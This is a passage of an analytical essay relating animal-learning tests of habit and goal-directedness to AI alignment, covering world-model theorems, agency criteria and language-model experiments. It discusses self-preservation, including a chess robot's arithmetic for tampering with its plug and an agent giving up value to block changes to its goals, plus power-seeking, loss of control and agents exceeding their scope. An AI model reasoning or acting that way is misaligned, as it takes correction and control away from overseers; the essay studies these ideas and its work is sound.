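With a true probability of 0.8, the chance of more than seven pellets is 0.68, so for *r* = 7 an optimal agent pursues "more than seven". The chance of more than eight is only 0.38, so for *r* = 8 it pursues "at most eight". The observer can work out from this switch, without seeing any pellets, that the probability lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 presses instead of ten, the switch comes at *r* = 80 and the range narrows to between 0.794 and 0.804. An imperfect agent may switch a little early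 or late, which widens the range. Repeating the procedure for every situation and action gives the whole model.

The argument does not apply to agents with only immediate goals, because they never face such a choice. If one lever produces a pellet 80 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, an agent that wants a pellet on the next step only needs to know which lever is better. It would make the same choice if the figures were 50 and 40 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any information about a given transition probability from the policy of an agent that is optimal for immediate goals alone.

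They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, and to somewhat less general agents.

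### What the theorem leaves open

Shimi suggests that goal-directed behaviour is model-based. The theorem supports a connection between the two, but only for agents that can take on many different long-term goals. It doesn't apply to a rat that presses a lever for an immediate pellet, which a psychologist would count as goal-directed. Nor does it apply to an agent with a single fixed goal, such as a network that can only play chess to win, and many alignment theorists worry about fixed goals in particular. Richens and colleagues mention an earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, that comes closer to this case. It shows that agents that adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned a causal model.

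The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for any particular purpose. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history would only look up its answers, but an observer could still extract an accurate model from it by using the questions about pellets. Such a table would be impossibly large in any realistic environment, so a real agent with these abilities probably does compute something, but the theorem doesn't show what.

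Encoded information alone doesn't meet the belief criterion. Bush and colleagues made alterations to test whether a representation controlled one network's moves, and the theorem doesn't replace that test. Examining a network's internals can also reveal knowledge that the theorem misses, because an agent might have a good model but plan badly with it.

Finally, the method recovers how the environment works, not what the agent believes about it. These differ in an extinction test, where the rat may still expect pellets that no longer come. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure would return the agent's own model if we assumed instead that its choices are close to optimal according to that model, whether or not the model is accurate. Psychologists could in principle use this to measure what an animal expects a lever to do, but they would need an animal that pursues goals such as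 "at most eight pellets" on request.

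## Time horizon, scope and resistance to change

A rat that passes a devaluation test shows that one of its actions depends on the current value of one outcome. Psychologists need little more than that to call the action goal-directed, but most arguments about dangerous AI require a system that also plans far ahead, knows its own situation and may resist changes to its goals.

### Six criteria for agency

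The AI researcher Richard Ngo has tried to spell out these further requirements. He was dissatisfied with existing accounts of goals because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, and the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows what goals a system is likely to have. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, but Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He instead proposes six abilities that a system can have to varying degrees.

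| Criterion | What it requires | Does a rat that passes a devaluation test meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | Partly: it knows what pressing does, but perhaps not that someone could alter it |
| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Not shown: a stored prediction of where pressing leads is enough |
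| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes, for this action |
| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | Not shown: the food comes within seconds |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Doubtful: it usually keeps pressing to some extent |
| Flexibility | Adapting its plans when circumstances change | Yes, for a change in the food's value |

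Ngo thinks that most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to varying degrees. He counts a GPS navigator as slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around traffic, but thinks a calculator probably meets none of the criteria.

The two fields come closest on consequentialism and flexibility. They are furthest apart on scale, the far-sightedness that the 2021 review found in nearly every alignment source. Ngo requires only that long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes affect present choices. He also thinks scale depends on how a system thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more certain that one arrives. Most people don't, partly because of the cost, but also because they are thinking "get a coffee" rather than "maximise the probability that I have coffee". Ngo suggests that an AI system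 might think about all its goals in this limited way.

An experimenter could adapt outcome devaluation to test for scale. The immediate result of an action would stay the same, but something the action causes a month later would lose its value. If the system knew about the connection and changed its behaviour now, its goals would extend at least a month ahead.

### The length of a task and the reach of a goal

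The length of the tasks a system can complete is a separate matter. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this as a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

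A long time horizon shows that a model can keep a task on course through many steps, but not that it cares about anything after the task ends. The model may not even have chosen its first steps for the sake of the last ones, because it could be working through a to-do list one item at a time. In people, too, the ability to complete long tasks is separate from concern for the distant future. Someone can work reliably through an eight-hour shift without any plans for the next day. The theorem about world models has a similar limit, since it links success at long sequences of goals to accurate knowledge and not to an interest in the distant future.

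Training agents on small-scale goals may lead them to develop large-scale ones. Ngo points out that developers always train agents in small environments, so agents would have to acquire large-scale goals by generalising from smaller ones. People seem to have done this, since some try to influence events centuries away even though evolution never selected people for caring about such events. Developers also have a reason to encourage far-sighted goals, because a system that ran a company would have to weigh consequences over years or decades.

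### Instrumental subgoals

An *instrumental subgoal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any advanced AI system will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and protect its utility function from modification, unless its designers counteract these tendencies. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates this with a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible. The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that.

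Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands the argument. But the argument assumes a good deal about the robot, including that it counts wins after today. Suppose the robot wins five games a day and its owner plans to unplug it tonight. If it tampers with the plug, it will win one game fewer today but can play for another 30 days. If it counts all its future wins, tampering yields 4 + 30 × 5 = 154 wins and doing nothing yields 5. If it counts only today's wins, tampering yields 4 and doing nothing yields 5, so it leaves the plug alone.

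The robot therefore needs consequentialism, and enough scale for the loss to fall within the period it cares about. A few minutes is enough for a robot that might be switched off while fetching coffee. The chess robot also needs enough self-awareness to know that the plug is its own, and it has to consider plans that involve tampering with plugs. A program that considers only chess moves will never consider such plans, however well it plays. If the owner then tries another way to stop the robot, it needs flexibility too. Passing a devaluation test would establish only a small part of this.

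Even an agent that met all six criteria might not seek power. Ngo gives the example of a highly capable agent whose goal is to remain subordinate to people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, if the chess robot counted defying its owner as a loss of 200 wins, tampering with the plug would be worth −46 wins.

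In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues approached the question by counting the goals for which an agent would do better to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Of the six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states, four put the highest reward in the room, so a patient agent would usually do better to stay on.

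In reply, Thorstad replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. With ten such states, the same method favours counting sheep ten times out of twelve. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally concedes that the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them.

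I find this convincing against the counting method, but Omohundro's argument depends instead on which values training produces. Thorstad doubts that they will be extreme enough, and reports that GPT-4o said no when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because a model may answer correctly about what it should do and still act differently. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim about power is at least partly true but may not predict much unless we know an agent's final goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

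### Following a changed value and resisting the change

Alignment theorists worry about an agent that acts to prevent its values from changing. Such an agent could still pass a devaluation test, because the test begins only after its values have changed.

In the earlier lever example, each press is worth 7 to an agent that likes pellets. The agent expects to press 100 more times, for a total of 700. It then learns that someone will alter it overnight so that it no longer cares about pellets and instead values each rest from pressing at 7. By its present values, a future spent resting is worth nothing, so it has a reason to give up as much as 700 in value to stop the alteration. If it fails, it will wake up with its new values and leave the lever alone from the start, which passes the devaluation test even though the agent did all it could to prevent the devaluation.

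Another agent might judge each future by the values it would have at the time. Both futures would then be worth 700, so it would have no reason to interfere, but it would pass the test just as well. Systems that fail the test can also differ in whether they resist.

| | Allows the change | Acts to prevent the change |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour follows a changed value | Minimax player whose scores anyone can edit | Agent that judges the future by its present values |
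| Behaviour does not follow it | Tic-tac-toe table | Table with an extra entry for locking its case when someone reaches for it |

Passing the animal test is therefore evidence neither for nor against resistance to change. It shows that the outcome's value guides the action, which would also have to be true of an agent with an instrumental reason to resist. It also shows that the experimenter managed to change that value, but the rat had no warning of the injection and no way to avoid it.

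The rat's deeper desires may not have changed at all. If it wants to eat without feeling sick, it stops valuing the pellets because of what it has learned about them. An agent would normally welcome that sort of change, since ignoring it would mean eating food that makes it ill. It could still resist a change to the desire itself. (Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that would want to modify their own utility functions.)

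To test for resistance, an experimenter would have to warn the animal of the change and let it work to prevent the change. A rat might learn to avoid an injection of lithium chloride, but presumably because nausea is unpleasant rather than because it wants to keep liking sucrose. The delayed injection used by Balleine and colleagues would be a suitable control, because it came too late to put the rats off sucrose. If a rat worked harder to avoid the immediate injection than the delayed one, that would be some evidence that it was protecting its tastes. An agent that prevented the change would keep working for the food and might look habitual, unless the experimenter checked whether it still liked the food.

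### Could habits alone be dangerous?

A system made only of habits would have no instrumental reason to resist change or seek power. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the risk to agency itself and warn that systems that plan and pursue goals across almost all human tasks could lead to an irreversible loss of control. If they are right, systems that don't plan should be much less dangerous.

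But a system can gain power without aiming at it. Ngo's example is an agent that trades on the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society. If people gave it enough money, it could do great harm without a plan. He also points out that humans came to dominate the world without anyone planning over centuries, because many individuals each extended their influence a little.

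Broad training also narrows the difference between habits and planning. A system that has practised in millions of situations may have a response for most of the obstacles people could put in its way. If it is still learning, it can find a way round new ones by trial and error. Habits alone therefore seem enough to cause serious accidents, and perhaps a gradual transfer of power to systems that nobody understands. They are less likely to let a system overcome people's countermeasures the first time it meets them.

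### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Many of these arguments assume that a system with the wrong goal pursues it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models' errors have this consistency. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, which is the error of the average response, and variance, which is how much the responses differ from one another:

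error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model always makes the same error, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025, so their results don't cover the strongest models of 2026. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in the long attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

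The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the trend was noisy and slightly reversed. The researchers also trained networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

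Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about harmful goals that developers train into a system by mistake.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense, since a model that almost always achieved its aim could still score close to 1. A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a model passes a programming test with probability *p*, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is *p*. A model that passes 99 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.99. Discussing this critique, members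 of the research team accepted that they had overstated some implications and said they had measured only how consistent errors are across samples, but one of them defended the result about task length as extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the original paper's conclusion.

Habits make the results harder to interpret. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay that inspired the study, noticed that simple responses to a stimulus, such as a thermostat's, count as highly coherent under the essay's idea of coherence. An overtrained rat that always pressed a lever for food it disliked would make perfectly consistent errors, so consistency doesn't show that a system has the wrong goal. Inconsistency doesn't show that it has no goal either, since a weak chess player wants to win every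 game but wins only some.

Lack of ability can also produce consistent errors. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by 11 model families. On tasks a model sometimes completed, failures came partly from gradual drift away from the steps that successful runs usually follow. On tasks it never completed, the model tended to take the same wrong path each time, which the paper interprets as a sign that it lacked the ability.

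In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their assigned scope, including the one described in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). However, an agent could do this because of a wrong goal, a habit or a mistake. Telling these apart would require changing what the agent gains by exceeding its scope and checking whether it still does so.

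## Tests on language models

Most of today's AI agents run on language models, networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In an early test, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a two-step task from psychology, written out as text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) report in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that GPT-3's choices showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes.

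This is weak evidence of planning, because Akam and colleagues had shown that an elaborate habit can produce the same choices. GPT-3's training text probably also included descriptions of the task and of how planners behave in it. A two-step task changes where the reward is found but keeps its value constant, so the result couldn't show whether GPT-3's choices depended on that value.

### Using the abilities it has

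In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues describe the contrast between goal-directed and habitual behaviour and list outcome devaluation among the existing tests, but the tests they adapted from psychology measure persistence. In a progressive ratio task, for example, a person has to do more work for each further reward of the same size, and the experimenter records when they give up.

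Persistence is evidence of a goal only if the subject still wants what the work produces. Someone who keeps working for a reward they want in a progressive ratio task seems more goal-directed, whereas a rat that keeps pressing a lever after its reward has been devalued seems more habitual.

Everitt and colleagues score a model by comparing what it achieves with what it could achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

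Here "actual" is the model's average performance, "random" is the performance of a system that acts at random, and "achievable" is the performance the model would reach if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

The tasks involve three, four or five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error, typically about 10 per cent of the block's height. With four blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but averages 16.2 cm. Its score is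 (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

To find the achievable height, the researchers asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made the same errors but always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. A model that estimates heights poorly can therefore still be fully goal-directed, if it builds as tall a stack as its estimates allow.

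In a second task, they gave the model the heights and asked it to divide all the blocks into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The fourth task combined the third with measuring the heights.

Most of the eight models performed below their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, although they may have fallen slightly short in the tasks that required measuring. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers specified for them, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers, so their scores were lower. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something than when it only had to find the block's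 height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so.

The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score captures something fairly stable. Their ranking also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, and how often they measured a single block. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can get stuck repeating its last output, so the number of measurements "doesn't distinguish between habitual and deliberate behavior".

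A model might take a tenth measurement to improve its estimate, or because it has just written "measure" nine times. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by applying contingency degradation to measuring. This would mean making further measurements useless, for instance by telling the model the block's exact height. A model that measured to find out the height should then stop.

The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. They left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because these kept making up the results of their own actions. The scores cover only the goal in the prompt. If a model had learned to keep its answers short, that other goal would make it measure less carefully, and the formula would count this as a lack of goal-directedness.

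### Do outcomes affect effort?

Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, so there was no reason to bother. Its towers improved with the first message and got worse with the second. The second message resembles devaluation because it says the outcome is worthless, but it also discourages effort. A cleaner test would change the consequences of the work without mentioning effort.

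*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. The researchers used some of these choices to estimate a utility for every outcome, and the estimates correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the remaining choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They presented each task as a competition and promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise.

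| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when someone urged them to, but not when better writing would bring about outcomes they had said they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice task are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model in other tasks. Their experiment parallels Shah's argument about coherence, since the models' choices fit a utility function that doesn't predict what they do next.

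The models did not necessarily write out of habit. A low-ranked outcome was often still good, such as saving lives in a country that the model ranked low. If a model has no reason to save effort, it should write as well as it can for either outcome, but then urging should have made no difference. A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional.

The models wrote worse when winning would cause harm, which is closer to what a goal-directed writer would do. But the harmful text might have weakened the writing directly, just as such text sometimes triggers a refusal. An experimenter could check this by telling the models that the sponsor will fund the harmful project whoever wins. A model that wrote badly to prevent the harm would then have no reason to do so.

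### Useless keys and decoded maps

Arghal and colleagues changed a model's surroundings instead. They showed GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, whole grids with walls as text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, but reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it therefore didn't rely on the goal being in a familiar direction.

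The model was less reliable when the grid contained a useless object. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent).

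Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, going to the key resembles a habit, because the sight of the key triggers a response that no longer achieves anything. But the prompt explained keys and doors, so the model may have believed that it would need the key. Picking up the key also added no steps to the route it was on. A sharper test would be to tell the model that there are no doors, put the key further out of the way, and see whether the model still fetches it.

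The researchers also looked for the model's beliefs by training probes to predict, from its internal activity, what was in each square. The better type of probe got about 70 per cent of squares right, and its top prediction for the goal's position was usually within about two squares. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the maps decoded by the probes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

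Some of these matches must be due to chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so a mistaken move can easily be correct on a slightly different map. In the most maze-like grids, where fewer moves are correct, the figure was only 37.4 per cent.

After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from about 75 to 60 per cent, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent.

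It remains unclear whether the map controls the model's moves, so the belief criterion is unsettled. Bush and colleagues could redirect their Sokoban player by editing its decoded plans. But in this study, editing a single layer at the points where the probes worked had no effect, and the researchers could change the model's moves only by altering every layer at once. The desire criterion is untested because nobody made the goal square worthless.

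### Keeping to an old goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, the tendency of a model to move away from its assigned goal over a long task. Each of four models managed a simulated investment fund whose stated goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The model could buy and sell shares every simulated quarter. In some runs, it also received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

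The drift score measures how far the share of a model's budget invested in suitable companies falls under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. After 30 quarters of pressure, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models with the emissions goal. Telling the models firmly that their assigned goal was their only one reduced the drift significantly. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

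A model that changes course because of emails is responding to pressure, which psychologists would not call a habit. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to overtraining. The model's final goal was reducing emissions, but its instructions were to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to sell its polluting shares and buy cleaner ones. All four models drifted more from the final goal after pursuing profits for longer. Similarly, in the classic experiments, rats with long practice kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value.

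This pattern has simpler explanations. More quarters of trading also put more text between the model and its original instructions. The model also had to use a tool to discover that the fund had reached its target, so some models may have failed to notice. An experimenter could test the first explanation by replacing the trading with the same amount of text from unrelated work and checking whether the drift was just as strong.

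Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to match patterns as the text got longer, which fits the idea that repetition alone can build a habit. But the models' weights never changed, so whatever kept them buying the old shares was in the conversation. Starting a new conversation would have removed it, whereas a rat's habit persists from one session to the next.

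### Familiar answers to altered questions

Training on text can also lead a model to associate an answer with a familiar question. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday, there is no puzzle. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered 30 riddles in this way, so that each still looked like a riddle but had a plain answer. Both versions were given to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

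| | Original riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When a model got an altered riddle wrong, it had nearly always looked for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that no trick was needed. The researchers also gave the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

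Fascendini and colleagues collected all the models' answers without extended reasoning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on altered versions of 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles, and found that they also have trouble with such changes. In one familiar puzzle, the number of rabbits grows in the Fibonacci sequence. The altered version makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number stays the same. A reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the usual growth. In another case, a model treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typing error.

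To exclude cases in which a model had misread the question, Jang and colleagues counted only attempts whose opening paragraphs showed that the model had understood the altered conditions. Among these attempts, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 49 per cent of the altered problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 48 per cent of those from another collection. A similar model without reasoning training solved 59 and 56 per cent. The margins of error were six to eight points, so this difference is only suggestive. In failed attempts, the working increasingly resembled the solution to the original problem as it went on.

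This looks like habit in two respects. A familiar problem triggers a particular response, and the response is stronger when the model has learned the problem better. The recent experiments on people relied on the same kind of evidence, a bias towards the more practised response. However, that bias largely disappeared when people had two more seconds to think, whereas further thought often led these reasoning models back to the familiar answer.

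Another explanation is that the models were guessing what the questioner meant. Someone who types a famous riddle with one word changed may well have made a mistake, in which case the famous answer may be the helpful one. A model that reasons this way has a false belief about the question rather than a habit, and telling it that the wording is deliberate should correct that belief. The wording of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle came close to stating this, but the model still didn't accept it.

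Both studies changed which answer was correct, but neither changed the value of answering correctly. They show that models can respond to familiar cues when they should respond to the question, but they don't show whether a model would keep giving an answer after its outcome had lost value.

### A devaluation experiment for language models

Marc-André Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) comes closest to changing what a model's action achieves. Schulz (not the Schulz who tested GPT-3) trained pairs of identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. In each pair, one copy had a 90 per cent chance of a reward if it answered B and then A, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for starting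 with B.

Before this phase, all the copies had learned to answer B and then A. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave that sequence in 99 per cent of games. Their twins gave it in 15 per cent and mostly switched to the free option of answering A twice. So a learned action became less frequent once rewards no longer depended on it, as in contingency degradation.

However, the training program kept adjusting the weights throughout, making answers that lowered the reward less likely. A model with no representation of what its answers caused would have changed in the same way. Schulz was instead studying whether control over rewards affects later learning. In all eight pairs, the copy that had control learned a new task faster than the copy without it.

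Schulz and Scheuber have since proposed an actual devaluation experiment. They want to know when an AI system can serve as a model of a psychiatric disorder. Their example is compulsive behaviour, which could come from weak goal-directed control or excessive habit.

The experimenter would train two identical copies of a language model to earn rewards by giving particular responses to particular cues, one copy briefly and the other for a long time. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the model or by ceasing to reward that outcome in a separate phase without announcing it. In the final test, they would present the cues again without giving the model feedback, as in an extinction test with rats. They would also ask the model which response earns which outcome. Finally, they would disable the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, which corresponds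 to damaging the lateral striatum in an overtrained rat.

For a model that keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations make these predictions:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief against long training | Insensitive to devaluation after both | Insensitive only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
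| Silencing the link from cue to response | Still insensitive | Becomes sensitive again |

Schulz and Scheuber say they have not run the test they propose, and nobody else appears to have published such a test on a language model.

An experimenter would have to decide how to devalue an outcome for a language model. The reward in training is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, and it never appears in the model's input. The game would therefore need outcomes that do appear there, such as blue coins for one response and red coins for another, which the model can later exchange for reward. In the separate phase, the experimenter would give the model some blue coins that earn no reward when exchanged. The response for red coins would serve as a control, because if the model afterwards gave both responses less often, the extra training would have disrupted its behaviour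 generally.

Telling the model that blue coins are worthless is easier, but the result is harder to interpret, because a model that stops may be obeying what it took as an instruction. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models improved their work when someone urged them to, but not when an outcome they preferred depended on it.

### When text could produce the result

Language models, unlike rats, have been trained on many descriptions of devaluation experiments, including the finding that overtrained subjects keep responding for devalued food. If a model is given a record of its own long practice, it may keep responding because that is the most likely continuation of the text, and so could show the same pattern without having a habit.

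Schulz and Scheuber suggest a way to measure this risk when the prompt contains the material meant to change the model. Before the experiment, researchers ask language models from other developers to predict the result. If these models predict it correctly from the description alone, researchers can't tell from the result whether the tested model has a real habit or is just continuing the text.

They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after stories about trauma and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes in a person who read the same texts. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was in anything like an anxious state.

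Prediction is less useful when training has changed the weights, because there is no text to show the other models. For this case, Schulz and Scheuber propose a *told copy*, which is the same model before training, with a description of the training or the training examples in its prompt. The told copy takes the same test as the trained model.

Suppose a copy trained for a long time responds for worthless coins on 80 per cent of trials, and a copy trained briefly does so on 20 per cent. If untrained copies that only receive descriptions of long and brief training also respond on 80 and 20 per cent of trials, the descriptions alone are enough to produce the pattern. If both untrained copies respond on 20 per cent, long training has an effect that describing it does not reproduce.

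A small model might fail to use any description, so before drawing this conclusion, the researchers would have to show that the told copy can use one in another task. Schulz and Scheuber also acknowledge that a description in the prompt may not have the same effect as training, even if both contain the same information.

Silencing avoids much of the difficulty because the prompt stays the same, so a model that is only continuing the text gets no new cue to change its behaviour. If the overtrained model stops responding for worthless coins when researchers silence one pathway, that pathway was probably keeping the response going. However, such a pathway is hard to find. Researchers have located plans and goal positions in small game-playing networks, but Schulz and Scheuber point out that current architectures rarely have distinguishable components. Until someone finds such components in a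 language model, only the behavioural tests are available, and text about habits could contaminate them.

### What each result would mean for alignment

If a model stopped responding for worthless coins after both brief and long training, the outcome's value would be controlling its actions. That result would support one assumption behind the argument about misspecified goals but, as with a rat, it would not show that the model plans ahead or would protect its goals.

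If the model became insensitive only after long training, while its knowledge stayed intact, the behaviour that developers reinforce most heavily might be the least goal-directed. That could be good or bad for safety. A habit of asking permission before acting would persist even when asking no longer brought any benefit, but it might appear only in situations that resemble training. A harmful habit would also persist after it stopped serving its purpose.

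If a model was insensitive after both kinds of training and had not learned which response earned which coin, it would not be making a response in order to get the coin it earned. The argument about misspecified goals would then not apply to this behaviour, though the model might have learned what its actions achieve in other tasks.

The most worrying result for alignment theorists might fit neither explanation in the table. In this result, the model has learned what each response earns, continues after either kind of training, and is unaffected by silencing. It might then have a goal that the experimenter hadn't devalued, such as collecting coins regardless of what they can buy, and the devaluation test would misclassify this as a habit. The experimenter could check by telling the model that the old response no longer earns blue coins but a new one does. A model acting from habit should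 keep giving the old response, while one that still has the goal of collecting coins should switch.
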